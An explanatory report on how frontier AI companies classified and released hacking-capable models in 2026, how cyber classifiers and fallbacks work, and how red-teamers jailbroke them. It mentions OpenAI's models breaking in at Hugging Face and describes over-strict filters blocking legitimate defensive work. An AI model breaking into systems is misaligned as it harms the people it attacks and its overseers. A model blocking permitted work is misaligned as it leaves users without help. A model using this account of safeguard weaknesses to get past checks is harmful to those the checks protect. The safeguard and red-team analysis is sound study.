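Anthropic was worried about the model early on. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held its first 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Testing then showed the leap in hacking ability, and Anthropic decided to give the model only to selected partners for defensive work, under Project Glasswing.

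When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it considered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic still held the model back from general release for safety reasons, and stated in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

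*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the footnote as evidence that the policy had failed to gate the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only have meant that the danger was specific, not the kind of runaway general ability that the RSP covers. This reading is plausible, but it still means that the RSP would not have stopped Anthropic's managers from selling the model if they had been less worried about the danger, or more worried about revenue.

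Another critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, makes the narrower argument that Anthropic had already deployed the model before the announcement on 7 April, and so already owed the risk analysis that the RSP requires. Whether that is right depends on what counts as deployment, which is harder to say when a model goes to a few partners first.

Anthropic had already begun to rely less on fixed thresholds. Under earlier versions of its RSP, it had to decide for each threat whether a model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", and it described tests that could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. Since version 3.0, it still has to say which thresholds a model has crossed, but it gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk. This is partly for practical reasons. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of the tests with clear answers,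 so Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff. The company acknowledges that its capability assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgement.

Two months later, a company again did more than its rules required. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, but wrote that the model's test results were strong enough that it had "chosen" to block potentially harmful cyber uses in the public version, which it presented as going beyond what the tier called for. The blocks were stricter than those on any earlier Anthropic model.

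### Seven days in June

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 new partner organisations. It said everyone else had to wait because releasing models at the level of Mythos Preview to the public would require highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Axios reports that Penn pointed to internal evaluations and to attempts by staff and outsiders to break the safeguards.

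Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented the safeguards in a week. On 28 May it had already promised a general release within weeks, and by 5 June outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts to break very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. So the safeguards were probably already being tested on 2 June, and "yet to develop" presumably meant "yet to finish", though a reader of the post would not have guessed that.

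Anthropic also wrote in the post that the challenge was to make safeguards "both strong and precise enough", but for the launch it required only that they be strong. Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", and accepted that this would affect some legitimate security and scientific work. Anthropic could therefore release the model's general capabilities without solving the harder problem of letting defenders use its cyber skills while keeping attackers out. According to Nolan, early data showed at least 95% of sessions running entirely on Fable 5, so most customers would rarely notice the safeguards.

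This account reasonably explains how both statements could be true, but nobody outside the company could check it at the time. The 2 June post didn't specify what test result would count as robust enough, so there was nothing to compare the later results with. Anthropic published a good deal of testing on the day of the release, including the UK AI Security Institute's partial jailbreak, but it had already made the decision by then.

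Press coverage raised doubts beyond the speed of the change. Nolan noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering, and that users had previously complained about its filters blocking harmless requests. The filing doesn't show that money drove the decision, but it gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to want the safeguards approved, and the people judging them worked for the company.

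Anthropic also had a less selfish reason to hurry. In the same post, it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without such safeguards. If so, a long delay would help defenders little. But a developer can use this argument to justify almost any release, and it doesn't help establish whether a particular set of safeguards works.

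### OpenAI releases a Critical model

OpenAI kept the High classification through its next public models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated on 7 August that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High but not Critical. That would put GPT-5.5, released between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6, at High too.

The same announcement concerned the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical classification. It had used the same reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex, one level lower. This time the classification disrupted OpenAI's own work, because the company stopped internal activities with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model with tools, where previously it had monitored only training and evaluation.

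OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The extra monitoring of Astra followed directly from the threshold, but not all of these measures did, because OpenAI was also responding to its own models' break-in at Hugging Face.

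By 1 September OpenAI had firmly concluded that Astra was Critical, having earlier said only that it could not rule this out. Its main evidence was working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, not just two, so the company seems to have interpreted it cautiously.

Astra went on general sale two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI first had to be satisfied about two dangers: people using the model for attacks, and the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. It judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from both. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use Astra to review code for security but not to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first.

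Even OpenAI's highest level didn't keep a model from the public for long. It changed what the company had to do before the release and, above all, internally. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is very probably also Critical, because it did at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range.

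| Model | Release in 2026 | Cyber level | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | High, as a precaution | General public |
| Mythos Preview | April | None under the RSP | Vetted partners |
| GPT-5.5 | April | High, by inference | General public |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Tier 1, the lower tier | General public (Fable 5), vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | General public |
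| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | General public, with advanced cyber functions for testers only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical, by inference | General public |

### Google and Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to vetted security experts. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, who wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards, and gave no date for a wider release.

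The wait lasted about two weeks. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google then opened the model to subscribers and developers with improved protections, including refusals to write exploits. That was long enough to fix problems that testers find quickly, but probably too short for defenders to find and patch many flaws before everybody else got the model. The wait must therefore have mainly helped Google improve the safeguards.

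Google repeated the approach with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports that initial access was limited and that the model, without guardrails, scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls Critical, had scored 42.4%. The two companies may have run the test differently, but the scores suggest that the models are in the same range. Google explained the restrictions on both Gemini models in terms of gradual deployment and feedback from early users, so outsiders can't tell from its explanation how dangerous it thinks the models are.

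### Fixed thresholds or judgement

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that a company can write them before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it has less reason to fool itself. Outsiders can also later hold the company to what it wrote. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" and an explanation of how they guide decisions to accept a risk. Anthropic once also expected thresholds to become points around which companies and governments could coordinate, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

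Thresholds also give a company time to prepare. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, and it had worked on the safeguards for months by the time GPT-5.3-Codex needed them.

Mythos Preview is the best objection to these thresholds. It was the most capable hacking model of its time, yet the RSP would have let it go on sale, because a threshold protects only against dangers that its writers foresaw. Terms such as "many" and "reasonably hardened" are also open to interpretation, and companies can rewrite the documents. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. That exception weakens a threshold most under intense competition, when the threshold would be most useful.

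Judgement can take account of circumstances that written rules don't cover, and of a model's benefits. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that companies must weigh what a model does for defenders, because many cyber skills are dual-use. A threshold that measures only how well a model attacks can't account for this. Two models with the same score might deserve different treatment if defenders have already patched the flaws that one of them can find.

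But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is using good judgement or doing what is convenient. Anthropic restricted Mythos-class models in April and released one in June, and both decisions were discretionary. The RSP did not require the restriction, so it set no conditions for lifting the restriction. Even if the restriction was responsible, the same discretion allowed the release, and a company under more financial pressure could use that discretion with less care.

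The two approaches can be combined, and in part they already are. The companies used judgement to be stricter than the evidence or the rules required when they treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and added blocks to Mythos 5. There is little wrong with that, but using judgement to loosen a restriction is more worrying. A useful rule would let a company restrict a model for any reason, but require it to publish in advance what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. For example, on 2 June Anthropic could have named the tests that Fable 5's safeguards still had to pass, and a week later everyone could have seen whether they had passed them.

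## How safeguards block or redirect cyber requests

The safeguards Anthropic judged ready in June 2026 leave Fable 5's hacking ability in place but are meant to stop customers from using it. A developer might, for example, ask Fable 5 to search an online shop's login code for a way to get in without a password.

### One request, step by step

Fable 5 starts to process the request normally while a probe reads the model's internal activations and estimates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe screens all traffic, including requests for recipes.

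A probe is much simpler than a language model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to detect requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later modelled Fable 5's cyber safeguards on that system. The basic calculation fits on one line:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, and W is a list of weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of harm. Fable 5 computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

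A single word such as "exploit" could raise the score in a harmless conversation, so the researchers averaged the score over a run of consecutive tokens during training. This trains the probe to respond to sustained signs of harm.

If the score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a classifier that is itself a language model. In the published design, this classifier reads the request and then the answer, in batches, as the main model writes it. It reads both because attackers use code words. For example, an answer about food flavourings looks harmless without the question, which used "food flavouring" to mean a chemical reagent. For Fable 5, Anthropic combines the classifier's result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation.

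A flag from the probe only leads to a closer look, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users. In an earlier version of the weapons system, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger classifier. The small model used about a third as much computing per exchange as the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, screening used 0.33 units per incoming exchange and the closer look added an average of 0.10. Screening therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, which is why replacing the small model with a probe saved so much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system adds roughly 1% extra computing, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

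If the system blocks the shop developer's request in Claude's web, desktop or mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the developer sees a notice naming the model that replied. By default, software that calls Fable 5 directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) receives only a refusal, which includes the category of the problem. API customers can arrange for another model to take over, but in November 2026 they still had to set this up themselves.

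Opus 4.8 allows bug finding, so the developer still gets help, though from a weaker model. A request for a working exploit should fail on Opus 4.8 too.

Anthropic did not originally notify users of every safeguard. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, reports that the restriction on frontier AI research at first applied without notice to an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it secret sabotage. Anthropic turned it into an ordinary fallback two days after the launch. That share of traffic is small, but customers who don't know which restriction applies can't tell a blocked request from a bad answer.

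### Why Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran a set of cyber tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to another model, and Fable 5 made no progress on any of the tasks. When the fallback is on, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so any progress the product makes on such tests must come from Opus 4.8.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security researcher, found the same thing. On authorised, multi-step exploitation work, Fable 5 handed every turn to Opus 4.8. He told Information Age that this was an early signal and not a scientific result.

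The match with Opus 4.8 isn't perfect, because Fable 5 could do some of the work itself before a flag. On ExploitBench, the flag came after an average of 27 turns, about a tenth of the model's 300-turn budget. Fable 5 also handles any request that the classifiers don't recognise as cyber work, so the comparison depends on how hard the classifiers are to evade.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic didn't follow its June rule of falling back to the newest Opus model. According to Anthropic, most Claude apps still send Fable 5.2's blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 when its cyber safeguards trigger. Anthropic probably chose Opus 4.8 because it was the last Opus model that was bad at writing exploits.

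This keeps the fallback's cyber skill at the level of May 2026. But the fallback also falls further behind Fable with each release, so a customer whose harmless request is redirected to it by mistake loses more than before, even if such mistakes are rarer.

### Four categories of use

When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block.

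| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system; hiding malicious software from antivirus programs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow in many cases, but block a large fraction |
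| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; studying logs after a break-in | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Although taking malicious software apart may sound alarming, Anthropic classifies it as benign because defenders do it to understand an attack. Penetration testing is a lawful profession, but it is in the second-highest category because it imitates an attack as closely as possible. Anthropic prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it blocks, such as evading antivirus programs.

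The scheme doesn't cover cheating in computer games, solving captchas or running scams that involve no malicious software. These activities are related to computer security, but Anthropic leaves them to other classifiers or doesn't consider them harmful.

The line between low-risk and high-risk requests is hardest to apply to vulnerability searches. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and high-risk if only Fable could. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it, so a classifier has to estimate the risk from the request, or from Fable's answer as it appears. The correct classification also changes as rival models improve.

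Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by also blocking requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin includes a good deal of low-risk work and some benign work. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

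### The arithmetic of false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly stops harmless people. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions with a model are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. It stops 950 harmful sessions and misses 50, but it also interrupts 39,960 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 40,910 flags, about 2%, are correct.

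The classifier is still useful, because a flagged session is about 23 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But there are so many harmless sessions that even a small error rate produces a large number of false flags. If only 100 of the million sessions were harmful, about 0.2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

A company that closed an account after every flag would therefore lose about 42 honest customers for each attacker it caught. A fallback is a much better response to a signal this weak, because most of the people it affects only get a somewhat worse answer.

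The company can also change the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a session. The table adds two other thresholds for the same classifier, and a better classifier. All the rates are assumptions.

| Setting | Harmful sessions stopped | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions interrupted | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%) | 800 | 200 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
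| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 4%) | 950 | 50 | 39,960 | 2.3% |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 12%) | 990 | 10 | 119,880 | 0.8% |
| Better classifier (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1.6%) | 950 | 50 | 15,984 | 5.6% |

Going from the loose to the middle setting stops another 150 harmful sessions and interrupts another 29,970 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless sessions for each harmful one stopped. Going from middle to strict stops only 40 more and interrupts another 79,920, or about 2,000 for each. Catching the last few attackers interrupts so many harmless sessions because the attackers' requests look most like ordinary work.

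Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the attacker would have got. Two thousand slightly worse answers are easier to justify when they keep a working exploit from somebody who wants to shut down a hospital than when they hide a flaw that any free scanner would find. A larger safety margin makes sense for a model like Fable 5, which is far more skilled than its rivals when nothing is blocked, but it makes less sense as those rivals catch up.

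Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce false alarms without letting more attackers through, a company has to build a better classifier, as in the last row.

### What customers noticed

At launch, Anthropic reported a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well as cybersecurity. The weapons classifiers on which this system was based had done much better, refusing only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Comparing sessions with queries exaggerates the gap but doesn't fully explain it. Fable 5's safety margin was also unusually large, and ordinary programming has far more in common with hacking than ordinary conversation has with making nerve gas.

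An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users get interrupted. The figure could be below 5% even if security professionals saw fallbacks all day, as long as most customers never saw one. Early complaints suggest that something like this happened. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, thought it was reacting to keywords. The probe's training should prevent it from doing so, but with a wide enough safety margin, the result can look the same to a user.

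Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. A few weeks later, Anthropic published a list of categories that classified incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of this rerouting was a mistake by the company's standard.

Anthropic responded to the complaints by acknowledging that the filters were still stricter than ideal and saying it would narrow them as soon as possible, Bai reports. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also conceded that they were a little too reactive at launch. Anthropic was honest about the trade-off, but its reply didn't help a forensic analyst who was paying twice Opus 4.8's per-token price to use Fable 5 and getting answers from Opus 4.8.

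The fallback also complicated independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined score of 22.0%. If that is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, three times the upper limit that Anthropic gave for sessions. The rate may be higher because the test contains more science and security work than everyday use does.

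In July, Fable 5's safeguards began flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Before restoring the model, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic said the classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, but gave no percentage for the increase in harmless requests flagged.

Later versions reversed the trend. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios. In November, Help Net Security reported that in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall. If cybersecurity and biology account for nearly all blocks, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% =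 55%).

Over the five months, blocks probably fell by less than the 84% that two successive 60% cuts would produce, because the first cut applied only to some users. If Anthropic measured that first cut against Fable 5 as it stood in August, part of the cut also merely reversed July's increase.

Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards sooner than its cyber ones. In early August, it announced a cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks, without waiting for a new model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Much of the initial strictness was easy to remove because Anthropic had diverted most biology and chemistry questions at launch, including ones about laboratory results and symptoms.

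Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the drop in blocks came from a better classifier, as in the last row of the table, and not from a looser threshold. Users can confirm only that they see fewer blocks.

The safeguards still block some defensive work. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 switched to Opus 4.8 when asked for a plan to harden an application against attack. Le Goff adds that the 55% reduction in false positives comes from Anthropic's own tests and doesn't predict how likely a refusal is for any particular customer.

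### The layers behind the classifiers

Classifiers act during a conversation, within seconds. Anthropic adds other measures that can stop harmful requests the classifiers miss. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, controls who can use which version, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which it calls offline monitoring. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

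Offline monitoring is mainly useful against attacks spread over many requests. An attacker might ask about a company's network on Monday, ask about an old piece of software on Tuesday, and request a small script on Wednesday. Each request could look harmless on its own.

Looking at several sessions together also helps reduce false alarms. With the assumed rates of 95% and 4%, a classifier would flag an attacker in all of five sessions about 77% of the time. If its mistakes were independent of each other, it would flag a harmless user in all five only about once in ten million times. The mistakes aren't independent, however, because a penetration tester does similar work every day and keeps triggering the same classifier. Requiring repeated flags therefore works very well for ruling out ordinary programmers, but it doesn't distinguish professional testers from criminals.

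A company can search for such patterns only if it keeps the conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. Business customers had been able to use other Claude models under an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic says it uses the stored data only for safety, including finding new jailbreaks and reducing false alarms, and never to train new models. It logs every time an employee looks at the data and deletes almost all of it after 30 days. Information Age reports that Anthropic may keep prompts for up to two years if they break its usage policy.

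Some customers considered the retention rule a serious drawback. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, sources told The Verge. A bank or software company that sends confidential material to a model has to worry about every extra copy, whatever the reason for keeping it. The rule also applies to all customers, whereas the classifiers mainly affect people who do security or biology work.

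Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on prompts and responses that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. When Fable 5.2 came out, the system was in private beta with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention. The classifiers still work for them, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored record it introduced to catch slower attacks. This is a sizeable exception to a rule that covered "all traffic" when it began in June, and commercial pressure seems the most likely explanation.

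### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI was redirecting risky requests four months before Fable 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated classifiers also checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with less cyber skill. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but warned that the classifiers would sometimes reroute legitimate work or work unrelated to security.

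OpenAI's basic approach is the same as Anthropic's, but its early checks mostly applied to accounts, while Fable's fallback applies to individual requests. A developer whose account OpenAI had flagged could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining its programme for verified users.

An account-level check can draw on a user's history, so an attacker can't get around it just by rewording the last question. But a mistake can affect more of a customer's work. If OpenAI misjudged an account, the customer could lose the better model even for unrelated work, whereas a customer loses only one good answer when Fable's classifiers misjudge a question. OpenAI recognised that not everyone would want to join the programme, and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

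OpenAI was also slow at first to tell users when it rerouted their requests. The API's logs showed which model had replied, but among OpenAI's own products, only a test version of its command-line coding tool displayed a message. The others were due to follow within days. Users could report mistaken rerouting from inside the coding tool.

By September 2026, OpenAI was restricting cyber requests by task. GPT-6 Astra would review code for ordinary users but not write exploits for them. Anthropic had by then set nearly the same limits on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI had started by leaving GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities on and removing them from suspicious accounts, whereas Anthropic started by blocking almost all security work on Fable 5 and has since been allowing more of it.

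## How the safeguards themselves are tested

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, even though Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests. Checking a claim like that requires red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the safeguards.

In the easiest test, the company sends plainly harmful requests, without trying to trick the safeguards, and counts how many get through. Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in such tests, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers also reached the top score on a set of harmful examples. A safeguard must pass this kind of test to be useful, but passing shows only that it stops people who give up at the first refusal.

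### How long a safeguard should last

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it wrote that it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though it did not expect them to be perfectly robust.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why. A classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples. Better examples make the learned boundary more accurate, but it will always be wrong somewhere, and an attacker only has to find one error.

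Safes have long been rated similarly, by how many minutes a skilled person with tools needs to open one. But a burglar has to open each safe separately, whereas a jailbreak (a way of prompting or operating a model that gets past its safeguards) can work for everyone who learns about it until the company fixes it. So a standard of several days makes sense only if the company can also fix jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic promised to update its defences fast if a universal jailbreak became public, and later announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The only repair with known dates is the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report and had ready within 18 days of the model's suspension. Anthropic considered that jailbreak minor and was reviewing it with the government, so it might fix a serious one faster. If it didn't, attackers could have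 a working jailbreak for longer than the safeguard had held.

Anthropic also didn't define what would count as failing. A classifier might fail only when someone gets a complete attack out of the model or, by a stricter definition, when someone gets any forbidden answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got forbidden answers from Fable 5 within hours, so by the stricter definition Fable 5 fell well short of holding for several days. Anthropic released the model anyway, so it evidently meant something closer to the first definition.

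### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow, or task-specific, jailbreak gets the model to do one forbidden thing. A universal jailbreak unblocks most or all forbidden cyber tasks at once.

An example with invented numbers shows why Anthropic worries much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones. Suppose an attack on a company involves six forbidden tasks, and an expert needs two days to find a narrow jailbreak for each, or ten days to find a universal one. The universal jailbreak saves only two of the 12 days on the first attack. But if every new victim requires six new narrow jailbreaks, ten attacks take 120 days of jailbreaking with narrow jailbreaks and still ten with the universal one. The expert could also pass the universal jailbreak to people who could never have found it.

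A universal jailbreak may also reveal a flaw in the safeguards' overall design. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found a universal jailbreak that worked against an earlier generation of the company's classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching only that vulnerability.

Anthropic distinguishes a third group, minor jailbreaks, which unblock only the probably harmless requests in the safety margin. At the end of June, it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this group.

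Some disputes are about whether a finding counts as a jailbreak. Days after the launch, an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only overcome the model's own refusals, and that a true jailbreak would have to get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with a task such as a sophisticated cyberattack. This distinction is reasonable because the classifiers are the main protection, but it means that a count of zero jailbreaks depends partly on how the developer defines the term.

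### The attacks on Fable 5

Anthropic published results from several groups of attackers. Some tested Fable 5 itself, and others tested Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards and served as a stand-in.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
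| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 calls per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Two efforts of about five days each | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |

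In the two bounties, Anthropic paid people who got the protected model to complete an attack task. Gray Swan, a company that runs such competitions, hosted them. Entrants could use other software, but the protected model had to do the key intellectual work. Both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that also have defensive uses, and neither method carried over to other tasks without being reworked.

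Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each, so most must have been quick tries or small variations on earlier ones. That makes the number of attempts less impressive than it sounds. A thousand hours is still about half a year of full-time work for one person, but many people shared it, and a beginner's hour of testing is much less useful than an expert's.

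Anthropic acknowledges other limits. Entrants had no direct API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private bounty was also short and open only to people Anthropic had verified. It proved so hard that Anthropic started paying testers by the hour to keep them interested.

The automated attacker had neither technical handicap. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is the best of the Fable 5 tests for comparing models, because the same attacker tried the same tasks on each.

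It is less useful as an estimate of what criminals could achieve. According to SC Media, Anthropic says the tasks are mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server, and not representative of real cyber work. It therefore doesn't see the remaining 5% as a significant weakness. A test by 10a Labs, a security firm, gives this view some support. The firm spent about 20 hours trying to get the protected model to create ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared, so a long attack gives them more to recognise than a short one. But the attacker in this test was a version of Opus 4.7, and a human expert or a newer model might do better.

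AISI's results look much worse for Fable 5. About two days after its staff first jailbroke the model on single questions, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack in a row. They were still working on complete long tasks when Anthropic released the model.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

The bounties counted only completed attack tasks, so AISI's early success would have earned nothing. AISI counted an answer to a single question as a finding because it was studying how far the safeguards could be pushed. Because the tests counted different things, "no jailbreak in 2,000 submissions" and "a jailbreak within hours" can both be true of the same product.

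The attackers also differed. AISI's red-teamers used manual and automated attacks, and cybersecurity experts also probed the safeguards. The unnamed partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public. All 30 failed, but Anthropic could have prepared for them, so an expert team could still quickly find a new one that works.

AISI warned against using its times to rank products. They partly reflect its own preparation, because it had a shortened testing period and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. GPT-5.5 did worse than Fable 5, for which AISI had found no universal jailbreak when Anthropic released it. But because of the same testing limits, the comparison doesn't show how much stronger Fable 5's safeguards are.

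The results from Trajectory Labs, another firm that Anthropic hired, fall between those of the bounties and AISI. The firm found a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox using the stand-in, a serious task rather than one of the simple ones. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It then spent about five more days on a newer attack technique, with some success on single questions, limited progress on longer tasks and no universal jailbreak.

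Anthropic said publicly that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks "on our production system". This is consistent with the Firefox result only because Trajectory Labs attacked the stand-in rather than the production system. Anthropic designed the stand-in to show how Fable 5's safeguards would perform, so if the stand-in's good results count as evidence about Fable 5, it seems wrong to leave out the Firefox result.

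Together, the tests indicate that in June 2026 an ordinary user had almost no chance of getting a working attack out of Fable 5, while a skilled team could get fragments of one within days. Nobody had shown what such a team could do in a month.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

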